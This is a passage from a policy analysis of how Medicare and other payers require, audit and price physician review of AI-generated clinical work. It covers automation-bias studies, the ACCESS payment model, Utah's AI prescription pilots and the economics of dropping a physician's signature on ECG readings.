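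The researchers, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, had deliberately chosen films on which the software did badly, including many cancers that it had failed to mark. The study measured what happens when the software fails, so the average effect in a clinic would have been smaller. A 2011 review of other studies, also cited by Mousa, found that clinicians who received incorrect advice from a computer were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians working without one.

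Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

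Training in the use of AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received accurate advice, and the other received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The group with accurate advice scored 85% and the other group 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the physicians missed many of the errors even though they knew that AI makes mistakes.

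In another 2025 study, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with advice from AI. The advice improved the estimates overall, but participants replaced correct estimates with the AI's wrong ones at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Reviewers may also lose the skill to notice errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28% of patients before the centers introduced AI for some procedures and in 22% afterward. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of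 the decline.

### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms and one read the rest, using the software's marks as an aid. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and cut readings by 44%. Follow-up results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

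*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reported a similar result among 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. They chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The software prompted radiologists to look again if they were about to dismiss a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. They accepted roughly a quarter of about 4,000 such prompts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists had formed their own opinion first and rejected most of the prompts, so they were not just deferring to the software.

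General-purpose models can help too. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patients' care. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which suggests they were thinking about the model's answers.

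These studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but a payer deciding whether to keep requiring a person needs to compare a person using AI with the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved enormously since then, so cases where the AI is better are probably much more common now.

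A conscientious reviewer can fail to help because reviewers also change correct answers. Suppose software reads 10,000 images and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes corrects 100, but if the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, 98 mistakes are added. The reviewer changed almost 2% of the output, which looks like real checking, but reduced the number of errors by only two. A test of reviewers therefore has to include correct output as well as planted errors.

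### What billing records can show

An auditor with only billing records can count the services each physician billed each day. CMS publishes the physician time it assumes for many services in setting their fees, so the auditor can add up those times and look for days with more hours than a physician could have worked. The auditor may also find bills for readings on days when the physician was abroad, or a practice that bills for far more readings per physician than its competitors.

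These are reasons to ask for more records but are seldom proof. CMS's time estimates are often too long, and the date on a claim may be the date of the scan even if the physician read a week's scans in one sitting. Medicare's data also covers only its own patients, so a radiologist like Reddy, who read for many hospitals, could look much less busy there than in the company's own files. An insurer's records can show how many coverage refusals each doctor signed and how many the insurer reversed on appeal, but not what the doctor read before signing.

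To measure time per case, an auditor needs the logs of the system in which the physician viewed the images. The auditor should get them from the software's supplier or directly from the server where possible, because Reddy's company handed over fabricated logs. Counting corrections requires the software's original drafts, which may no longer exist if the practice overwrites them when the physician signs the final report.

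Neither kind of record can show how many errors the physician misses. To measure this, the auditor can have a second physician read a sample of the images without seeing the software's draft or the first physician's report, and then investigate the disagreements. This works poorly if the software is accurate. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the second physician has to read about 4,000 images to encounter 40 errors, and will miss some of them. The auditor can instead plant 40 known errors among the first physician's ordinary cases. This gives a similarly precise answer with far less work, but someone has to remove the errors before they reach a patient's record.

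## Care paid for by outcome, by the month or in cash

A payer has to worry about whether a physician read a test only if it pays for the reading. Traditional Medicare usually does, because it mostly pays fee-for-service, with a separate price for each visit, test or procedure. PHTI notes that this is still the main way of paying for professional care in the United States. Each price has its own conditions, and many require a physician. But if Medicare pays for a year of care for high blood pressure, the clinic doesn't bill for reading each ECG, so an auditor has no claim to reject when software reads one alone.

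One way to buy care like this is to pay a fixed sum per patient. Medicare, for example, pays private Medicare Advantage plans a monthly sum for each member, and some plans pay clinics the same way. The clinic keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it can profit by neglecting its patients. It earns nothing extra when a physician reviews the software's work, so it gains from the review only if the review prevents more expensive problems later.

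Outcome-based payment makes some of the money depend on a result, such as lower blood pressure, so the payer has less reason to specify who does the work. When patients pay cash, no insurer sets conditions, so any requirement for a physician has to come from direct regulation or from the patients themselves.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

ACCESS, short for Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions, combines a fixed payment with an outcome-based one. It is a voluntary CMS program for people in traditional Medicare. It began on July 5, 2026, and will run until June 30, 2036, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*. An organization that joins receives a yearly amount for managing a patient's chronic condition, mostly with technology such as apps and connected devices. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets these maximum amounts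 until the end of 2027:

| Track | Conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of abnormal blood fats, obesity and prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease or disease of narrowed arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints | $180 | None |
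| Behavioral health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The lower rate also applies in the first year if the patient's condition is already well controlled. For rural patients in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, CMS adds $15 in the first year toward the cost of supplying devices.

For a patient with diabetes, the $420 price includes a 20% share ($84) from the patient, which the organization may waive. CMS pays half of Medicare's $336 share over the first six months, at $28 a month, and withholds the other $168 until the year is over. The organization can collect all of the withheld money if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets and its patients do not get too much equivalent care from other Medicare providers. Up to 40% of the full price therefore depends on results, or half of the organization's income if it waives the patient's share.

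A patient can meet each target through either control or improvement. For blood pressure, the patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) must end below 130 or fall by at least 15 points. A patient with diabetes also has targets for weight and blood sugar. It counts as a failure if the patient misses one target or the organization never submits a final measurement. The 50% threshold is therefore stricter than it sounds. If patients had an 80% chance of meeting each of three targets, and the chances were independent, only 51% would meet all three. CMS expects to raise the threshold as organizations gain experience.

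### The clinician's role in ACCESS

Every participating organization must enroll in Medicare and appoint a physician as clinical director to oversee quality and compliance. It must also follow state licensing law, so it needs licensed clinicians for any work the state reserves to them. But CMS does not make payment depend on a physician's review of each decision. To keep billing, the organization must stay in touch with patients, monitor them and report measurements, but it may use any form of contact that suits their medical needs. One physician could be responsible for thousands of patients who get most of their day-to-day advice from software.

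CMS can depart from its usual rules because Congress allows the CMS Innovation Center to waive parts of Medicare law when testing new ways to pay. HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance professionals, lists waivers for ACCESS that let CMS pay outside the fee-for-service system and withhold money based on outcomes. The usual physician requirements still apply to ordinary claims. Organizations in ACCESS may not bill fee-for-service for their enrolled patients, so they cannot earn an interpretation fee by adding a physician's reading. Unaffiliated providers supply imaging and laboratory tests and bill Medicare for them under its usual rules.

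ACCESS does pay for one kind of human review. The patient's own clinician can bill about $30 each time they review the organization's updates and coordinate care, up to roughly $100 a year, according to Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked*. The clinician must document the review but, as with ECG reports, the record may not show how carefully they did it. The yearly maximum is more than half of the $180 that CMS allows for a year of managing depression.

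By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations into its ACCESS model, most of which had never served Medicare patients (PALTmed, 2026). By the July launch there were nearly 200 (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*). In September, CMS announced tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, to start in spring 2027. It also said it would extend the payment period for musculoskeletal conditions (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

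### Can an organization provide ACCESS care without much AI?

Many digital health companies doubted that these rates could sustain their operations. Rock Health's *CMS math* interprets the rates as a push for "automation over heavy clinician involvement" and says that CMS reportedly reviewed the business models of about 100 companies. Rock Health invests in and advises digital health companies, so it knows their costs but also has an interest in higher rates.

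The table gives a rough estimate of the most time a nurse could spend on each patient at these rates. The estimate is based on a nurse who costs $60 an hour, including overhead, and an organization that waives the patient's share and spends everything it receives on the nurse.

| Track | Minutes per month, first year | Minutes per month, later years | First year, if CMS keeps the withheld half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
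| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Musculoskeletal | 12 | None | 6 |
| Behavioral health | 12 | 6 | 6 |

A physician who costs $240 an hour could spend at most seven minutes a month on a patient with diabetes and three on a patient with depression. The actual time would be less, because the organization also has to pay for enrollment, software, reporting and often devices such as blood pressure cuffs.

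The rates are therefore too low for frequent physician visits, but they could pay for a nurse to call a patient with diabetes once a month. Much of the other work needs only simple automation, such as a blood pressure cuff that transmits its readings and a program that alerts the nurse to high ones. The claim that ACCESS is viable only with heavy use of AI is more convincing for depression and anxiety, because much of their treatment is conversation and six or twelve minutes a month leaves little time for it. It is also more convincing for later years, when CMS halves the payment.

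An organization could also make money by enrolling healthier patients. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out that the flat payments do not rise for sicker patients. The number of participants is weak evidence that the payments are profitable, because some participants may accept early losses to get into Medicare.

Stephanie Carlton, deputy administrator and chief clinical AI officer at CMS, said she hoped that by December 2028 technology would have shown "a massively deflationary impact on healthcare costs", according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. She called it a paradigm shift for Medicare to pay technology companies as well as clinicians and hospitals. She also asked what Medicare should pay for when general-purpose models already offer some health advice cheaply. Paying by outcome partly avoids that question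 because CMS does not have to price the software, but the agency still has to decide how much to pay for a result.

### CMS's roadmap for clinical AI

In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for AI in health care. Bettelheim reports that CMS calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. The agency acknowledges risks such as invented answers, biased algorithms and security flaws, but argues for weighing them against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors of existing care.

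That is a sensible principle, but the result depends on which patients and what care a regulator uses for comparison. Software that makes slightly more mistakes than a good physician could still help a patient who would otherwise wait three months for an appointment. The same software would mean worse care for someone who already sees a good physician promptly. A product could therefore improve care on average and still make it worse for some users.

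The roadmap also proposes outcome-based payment for AI that helps with chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. CMS wants to start with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy in stages. It also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, work with state Medicaid programs to test new ways to pay for AI, and develop national standards so that companies do not face different rules in every state.

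Some of CMS's plans are already policy. ACCESS is running, and CMS has announced its next tracks. The November payment rules recognized SaMS and clarified how AI can support prevention during Medicare's annual wellness visits. The "better than today" standard, the move into primary care, the Medicaid tests and the staged increase in autonomy are still intentions in a roadmap, which does not change any fee or condition of payment. To pay for more autonomous AI in ordinary Medicare, CMS would need new coverage decisions or payment rules. Congress would have to change the definition of physicians' services before CMS could pay for software's work as if a physician had done it.

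### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah lets software make some decisions that normally require a licensed clinician. In a pilot that began in January 2026, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs that treat chronic conditions. Politico reported at the time that patients pay $4 for each renewal and that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the AI could renew prescriptions without a physician's approval and refer doubtful cases to a physician.

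When a patient pays cash, no insurer has to agree that software may do the job, but Doctronic still needed relief from Utah's licensing rules. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to test AI, if the company accepts limits and reporting requirements. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". That wording fits software poorly, but a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI qualify as such a practitioner if the state authorizes it and the FDA has allowed the product onto the market.

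A second Utah pilot goes beyond renewals. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described three stages of oversight in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

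Nolla's AI is therefore assistive for the first 100 patients and becomes more autonomous as evidence accumulates, much as CMS proposes in its roadmap. But 500 patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if the physician would notice every mistake and found none in 500 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 600 mistakes among 100,000 patients. Most errors with acne creams would probably cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. Errors with some of the drugs that Doctronic renews could be much more serious, and 250 flawless renewals in a drug class would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%.

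A $4 fee also leaves little money for human review, since it would pay for about one minute of a physician's time at $240 an hour, before Doctronic's other expenses. The low price is possible because physicians eventually review few of the renewals.

At the event Fierce Healthcare covered, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, said that some patients who come in for a refill have a new tremor or another sign that the drug is no longer safe. Software can refer such a patient to a physician only if it has that information. This is a strong objection to a service that relies on patients' answers to questions, but clinicians may also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so it is a weaker argument that the service is worse than ordinary practice. Ehrenfeld now works for Aidoc, which sells AI that leaves the final decision to a physician.

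Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine argued at the same event that requiring a physician to review every AI decision can cause needless delay where the AI already performs well. She wanted to find out when a clinician's involvement improves the outcome and when it reduces the benefit of AI. Utah's pilots could help answer that question for renewals and acne, provided the companies also track outcomes for patients whose cases no physician reviews.

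### A proposal for falling prices

Chris Altchek and Adam Boehler, who both stand to profit from AI care, have asked Medicare to pay less for it. Altchek runs Cadence, which remotely monitors patients with chronic conditions. Boehler manages the investment firm Rubicon Founders and once directed the CMS Innovation Center, which now runs ACCESS. In *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices* (Altchek, 2026), they propose that Medicare publish a five-year schedule of prices that fall every year, starting with care for heart failure.

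Providers would receive a monthly fee for chronic care, adjusted for the complexity of the patient's condition, or a flat fee for a simple problem that a clinician reviews without a live appointment. Medicare would tie 20% of the payment to outcomes such as control of the disease and fewer hospital stays, measured against providers with similar patients. Providers could choose their own mix of AI and staff, and would keep the savings if their costs fell faster than the price.

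The benefit to Medicare would depend on the size of the annual cuts, which the proposal leaves open. Suppose the price starts at $100 a month and falls by 5% a year, while AI reduces the provider's cost from $90 by 20% a year. By the fifth year the price is about $81 and the cost is about $37. Medicare saves $19 a month per patient, but the provider's margin rises from $10 to about $45. Steeper cuts would save Medicare much more, but they could lead providers to skimp on care if their costs did not fall as expected.

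Altchek and Boehler state their interest openly, and lower prices would cost their companies money. But a guaranteed schedule would also give those companies years of predictable income, and heart failure is one of the conditions Cadence manages. The proposal also puts 20% of the payment at risk, compared with up to 40% under ACCESS. Altchek and Boehler are right that Medicare should collect some of the savings from AI. This happens slowly under the current fee formula because CMS has to revise the value of each service separately.

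They would also keep a clinician accountable for the care, including decisions about who reviews treatment and when a patient should see a doctor. But clinicians' pay is unlikely to fall along with the price of software. Each annual cut would leave less money for supervision, unless the provider needed less supervision.

### What payment for results can miss

ACCESS and the Altchek proposal both keep a clinician accountable, which gives that clinician a reason to test the software and investigate complaints, especially since CMS can remove an organization for poor safety or results. However, a physician responsible for a whole program may not examine any particular decision. The payer relies mainly on results to judge whether the software works.

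Programs that pay for results have had mixed success so far. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, attributes much of this to organizations that lack the systems to deliver and measure better care. Better data would help, but an organization can also meet a target without improving anyone's health.

Blood pressure is easy to misjudge because it varies from day to day. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 150 but measures 160 at enrollment. A final reading of 145 would count as success under CMS's rules, even if the average had not changed. An organization could make such results more common by enrolling people after one high reading and measuring them repeatedly near the end. In the cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, it may submit final results up to 90 days before the year ends, and the success still counts if the patient later gets worse.

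CMS has taken some precautions. It generally requires clinical measurements instead of patients' own reports, except for weight and questionnaires about pain or mood. Patients who drop out still count in the success rate, so an organization cannot improve its record by losing touch with those who do badly. Targets based on each patient's starting point also give organizations less reason to turn away people with very high blood pressure.

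Some harms would not affect these measures. The blood pressure target has an upper limit but no lower one, so a patient who fainted and broke a hip because of a dose the software recommended could still count as a success. An organization can also receive full payment even if nearly half of its patients miss their targets. Software that helped most people and seriously harmed a few could look like a good investment to the payer.

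Results also take time. CMS announced its new tracks about ten weeks after ACCESS began, before any patient had completed a year of care. Final measurements for patients who joined on the first day are not due until early September 2027, several months after the new tracks open. CMS can notice problems sooner from the measurements it collects every quarter, but these do not affect payment. A stroke or kidney failure that results from poor treatment may come years after CMS has paid for the care.

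## Calculating when a provider gains by dropping the human check

Where the law lets software work alone, a provider can sell either a reading signed by a physician or the software's reading by itself. The choice depends largely on what each earns, how long the physician's review takes and how many readings the provider can sell.

### The break-even condition

The calculation needs five quantities. The values here are for reading an ECG.

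| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| F | Fee for a signed reading | $8.35 | Medicare's 2026 national rate |
| w | Cost of an hour of the physician's time | $200 | Assumed |
| t | Review time per reading | 20 seconds to 2.5 minutes | Assumed, with some measurements from tests |
| P | Price of an unsigned reading | $1 | Assumed |
| L | Extra liability cost per unsigned reading | $0 at first | Assumed |

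If the software costs s per reading, the provider earns:

Signed reading: F − wt − s

Unsigned reading: P − L − s

The software costs the same either way, so it cancels out if the provider would sell equal numbers of each. The provider then does better to keep the physician as long as:

F − P + L > wt

The left side is what the provider loses by dropping the review, and the right side is the physician time it saves.

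L is an average over many readings. If unsigned readings led to one additional $400,000 claim per million, L would be $0.40. D3rx's *CPT Code 93010* attributes 0.01 of the ECG fee's 0.25 relative value units to malpractice expense, which is about $0.33. This amount is Medicare's allowance for a physician's reading and does not measure the risk of leaving the physician out. L could be much higher for a provider whose insurer excludes unreviewed readings.

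### Faster review makes the signature more profitable

At $200 an hour, the $8.35 fee pays for about 2.5 minutes of a physician's time. The shorter the review, the more of the fee the provider keeps:

| Review time | Physician's cost | Left from the fee | Readings per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 minutes | $8.33 | $0.02 | 24 |
| 2 minutes | $6.67 | $1.68 | 30 |
| 1 minute | $3.33 | $5.02 | 60 |
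| 20 seconds | $1.11 | $7.24 | 180 |
| 5 seconds | $0.28 | $8.07 | 720 |

If AI cuts the review from two minutes to 20 seconds, the provider keeps $7.24 of each fee instead of $1.68. An unsigned reading at $1 is then worth much less to the provider than a signed one. Better AI can therefore give a provider more reason to keep the signature while making the review behind it less thorough.

Twenty seconds is a realistic figure for a quick look. In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), two experienced physicians read 550 ECGs without AI and averaged about 23 and 24 seconds per tracing. Health professionals in a British study, *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, took 22 to 25 seconds for several common patterns, while the AI app took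 35 seconds or more.

The participants in these tests did not have to write the report that Medicare requires or compare the tracing with earlier ones, so ordinary work can be slower. In *Implantable cardiac monitors*, nine reviewers averaged 34 seconds for each ECG strip from an implanted heart monitor, but the two physicians among them read only about 37 and 27 strips an hour. At 27 an hour, a practice would keep $0.86 of an $8.35 fee. But the two physicians read only 95 strips between them, and the strips differ from a standard ECG.

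Time savings on one task may also overstate the savings on the whole job. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, cites an automated system that cut analysis from 490 seconds to 94. In a randomized Japanese trial of another system, AI shortened the average examination only from 14.3 to 13.0 minutes, although staff also took more than three times as many measurements. The review describes the expert's role as moving from measuring to verifying, which a hurried reviewer can most easily skip.

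The cost of running the software hardly affects this calculation. The model that Luo and colleagues tested took 0.24 seconds per ECG, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent even on a computer that cost $10 an hour to run. A clinic pays the vendor's price, which also has to cover development, regulatory approval and profit. Further falls in computing costs would save little on a task this small. AI changes the result mainly by shortening the physician's review. Computing costs would matter more for an agent that works on a case for hours.

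### When unsigned readings sell in larger numbers

A provider can sign only as many readings as its physicians have time for, while software can read far more. A physician who spends 20 seconds on each reading can sign 180 an hour. Those readings bring in $1,503, or $1,303 after the physician's pay. Before software costs, the provider would have to sell about 1,303 unsigned readings at $1 each to earn as much, or more than seven for every signed one.

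Software costs no longer cancel out when the volumes differ. If n is the number of signed readings, the number of unsigned readings needed is:

n × (F − wt − s) ÷ (P − L − s)

With software at $0.10 per reading, the provider needs to sell about 1,428 unsigned readings to match the profit from 180 signed ones. If each unsigned reading also adds $0.40 in liability, it needs to sell 2,570. If software and liability together cost as much as the price of an unsigned reading, no number of sales is enough.

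The answer depends heavily on the assumed $1 price. Cash prices for AI care are scarce, but Doctronic's patients in Utah pay $4 for a prescription renewal. If an unsigned ECG reading also sold for $4, about 326 sales would bring in as much as an hour of signing. That is fewer than two unsigned readings sold for each one signed.

A clinic that performs 30 ECGs a day cannot make up for a lower price by selling thousands more, so it has a strong reason to keep the signature. A company with a heart-monitoring app on millions of phones might find enough buyers. It could also keep selling signed readings and offer unsigned ones to people who would not otherwise pay for a reading. It would lose money only if too many of its existing customers switched to the cheaper version.

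### What a fee cut changes

A lower Medicare fee makes the unsigned reading more competitive. The table holds the review time at 20 seconds and the price of an unsigned reading at $1, and leaves out software and liability costs.

| Fee for a signed reading | Physician time the fee pays for | Unsigned readings needed to match an hour of signing |
|---|---:|---:|
| $8.35 (2026) | 150 seconds | 1,303 |
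| $8.16 (estimate for 2027) | 147 seconds | 1,269 |
| $4.18 (half the 2026 fee) | 75 seconds | 552 |
| $2.11 | 38 seconds | 180 |

At a fee of $2.11, the two options earn the same even at equal volume, so the fee would have to fall by about 75% before an ordinary clinic gained by dropping the signature. Much smaller cuts would hurt careful physicians. After a 20% cut, to $6.68, a practice would earn one cent on a two-minute review but $5.57 on a 20-second one. Practices would probably respond to moderate cuts by reviewing faster while still collecting the fee.

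CMS has started to cut fees on the grounds that physicians are becoming more efficient. For 2026 it reduced the physician work units and the time it assumes for performing the service by 2.5% for about 7,700 billing codes. The cut applies to procedures, radiology and diagnostic tests but not to services that Medicare pays for by time, such as office visits. CMS expects the affected services to take less effort as they become more common, physicians gain experience and technology improves (Davis 2025, *A Halloween "treat"*). It calculated the 2.5% by adding up five years of a general productivity adjustment. More recent data would have given 3.6%, and CMS plans to recalculate the cut for 2029.

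CMS did not measure how long each service takes. The AMA objects that the 2.5% cut rests on an assumption, and cites a study of 1.7 million operations in which surgery times rose by 3.1% between 2019 and 2023. That is a good reason not to cut surgeons' fees by a general average. The same average may also be far too small a cut for tests that AI has made much faster.

For an ECG reading, a 2.5% cut to the work component is about 14 cents, which pays for less than three seconds of the physician's time. The cut might not lower the fee at all, because reducing 0.17 work units by 2.5% gives 0.166, which rounds back to 0.17, the value D3rx lists for 2026. Even without rounding, and with everything else unchanged, ten such cuts over 30 years would leave a fee of about $7.08, still more than six times the cost of a 20-second review. CMS also raised the conversion factor slightly to keep the cuts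 from lowering total spending, so some of the money went to other services instead of returning to Medicare.

*New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversion factor for most physicians will fall from $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027. If the ECG reading keeps its 0.25 units, its fee will be about $8.16. *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that the cut is steeper than CMS first proposed. The factor is falling because a 2.5% increase that Congress made for 2026 only is ending (CMS, *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*, 2026), not because of AI.

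Other 2027 changes are closer to what CMS might do about AI. When a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, CMS will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two because it considers some of the work duplicated. It could apply similar reasoning when software has already done part of a physician's analysis. In July CMS also proposed to revalue remote monitoring because the devices may now cost less than it estimated.

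Fees for laboratory tests can fall much faster. Medicare can cut them by up to 15% a year from 2027 through 2029 under a law that ties them to what private insurers pay. No such law applies to ECG readings. If one did, the $8.35 fee would fall to $5.13 after three full cuts and below $2.11 only after nine.

### When the payer gains

A payer that accepts unsigned readings saves the difference between the two prices, but it may have to pay for treatment when an error goes unnoticed. Let e be the number of errors the physician prevents per reading, after subtracting any the physician introduces, and C the average cost of an error to the payer. At equal volume, the payer gains by dropping the requirement when:

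F − P > e × C

Dropping the physician's review of an ECG saves $7.35. Assuming each error costs the payer $5,000, the review is worth paying for only if it prevents more than about one error per 680 readings. A five-second review probably prevents fewer errors than a two-minute one, but the payer owes $8.35 for either. As AI shortens reviews, the payer may therefore get less protection for the same fee and have more reason to cut the fee or bypass the rule.

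The number of errors a physician would prevent is hard to estimate, and the two ECG studies had conflicting results. The British app identified every pattern correctly, while health professionals' accuracy ranged from 38% to 92%, depending on the pattern. Luo and colleagues found that their model was slightly more accurate than both physicians at recognizing STEMI, a severe type of heart attack. But its accuracy for unstable angina, a condition that can precede a heart attack, was 69%, compared with 80% and 84% for the physicians. Neither study tested physicians who reviewed the software's answer, so neither measures e directly.

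Private insurers can have more to gain than Medicare. Tynbil's *Electrocardiogram, Interpretation Only*, a price-comparison page, lists their typical negotiated rate as $9.55 in July 2026, or $15.85 when a hospital or other facility bills for the reading. A private insurer could rewrite its contracts to accept unsigned readings, but Medicare has less freedom because a statute requires the separate ECG fee.

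Dropping the physician requirement could also raise a payer's spending by increasing the number of bills. One million signed readings cost Medicare $8.35 million. If Medicare instead paid $1 for each unsigned reading, it would spend more once providers billed for more than 8.35 million readings, even without counting follow-up tests. A payer therefore has a reason to keep the requirement as a limit on volume, regardless of how much the physician improves accuracy.

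Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to increase spending at first. He said in September 2026 that it would "turbocharge the ability of the current billing systems to work more effectively", but he thought the long-term savings would justify the cost (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Altchek describes an arms race in which hospitals buy software to collect more for the same care and insurers buy software to pay less. Neither gives figures, but both describe AI that raises the number or value of bills without replacing the physician who signs them.

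### When the patient gains

Medicare patients would save little on the reading itself. They normally pay 20% of the fee once they have met their deductible, which comes to $1.67 for an ECG reading. Paying $1 in cash for an unsigned reading would save them 67 cents. Many have supplementary insurance that covers the 20%, so they would pay more by using cash. Uninsured patients could save much more, since a clinic may charge them well above Medicare's rate.

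Saving time is usually a better reason. If a clinic visit takes two hours and the patient values that time at $20 an hour, a reading at home saves $40. The patient gains if the expected harm from leaving out the physician is below $40. This is plausible for a healthy person who wants to check a harmless flutter and already owns a device that can record it. It is a bad choice for someone with chest pain, who may need blood tests and treatment that an ECG reading can't provide.

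A cash price of $1 can be a good deal for the patient and the seller and still raise Medicare's spending. If the software wrongly finds a problem, the patient may go to a doctor for more tests, and Medicare may have to pay for them even though it never paid for the original reading.

### Duty, reputation and the risk of getting caught

The model assigns no cost to a short review, but Medicare may reclaim the fee if the record does not show that the physician interpreted the tracing. AAPC's *Reader Question* points out that the machine's report is not enough, because the payment for running the test already covers that report.

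A physician who cuts the review from two minutes to 20 seconds saves $5.56. Signing without looking saves only another $1.11, and a 1-in-9,000 chance of a $10,000 False Claims Act penalty would cancel that gain. A 20-second review is also much harder to prosecute than no review, so the physician has more reason to shorten the review than to skip it altogether.

The model sets no minimum review time, so the review could shrink to a few seconds. Many physicians would refuse to work that way because they feel responsible for the patient, and an employer that pressed them to sign 180 readings an hour might struggle to keep them. A physician who insists on two minutes gives up $5.56 per reading compared with a hurried colleague. If the physician is salaried, the employer bears that cost and has a reason to set quotas.

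A hospital that missed a heart attack on an unsigned ECG could lose patients and referrals worth far more than the lawsuit, and that loss would add to L. But patients cannot easily tell how carefully a physician reviewed an ECG before signing it, so concern for its reputation gives a hospital more reason to keep the signature than to lengthen the review. If unsigned readings became common and proved accurate, the signature would lose some of its value as a selling point.

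## Judging payment rules against direct regulation

The law may forbid a provider from dropping the physician even when doing so would be profitable. Illinois, for example, reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it counsel clients, and a professional must review any treatment plan it writes. The table compares this law with Medicare's ECG rule on five tests.

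| Test | Medicare's ECG rule | Illinois's therapy law |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to repeal? | CMS can rewrite the coverage rule after public comment, but only Congress can redefine physicians' services | The state legislature can repeal it, and Congress could override it |
| Who enforces it? | Medicare's contractors, the Justice Department and whistleblowers | A state licensing agency |
| Whom does it reach? | Anyone who bills Medicare for reading an ECG | Anyone who offers therapy in Illinois, including for cash |
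| Does the public know about it? | Probably few people outside medical billing | It made national news |
| Does it aim at safety? | Mainly at cost | Yes |

### How hard each kind of rule is to repeal

A rule's legal form affects how easily officials can repeal it more than whether the rule concerns payment.

| Where the requirement is | Who can remove it | What that takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
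| Statute | Congress | A new law | Medicare's definition of physicians' services |
| Regulation | CMS | A published proposal, normally 60 days of public comment, and a final rule that answers the comments | Supervision levels for diagnostic tests |
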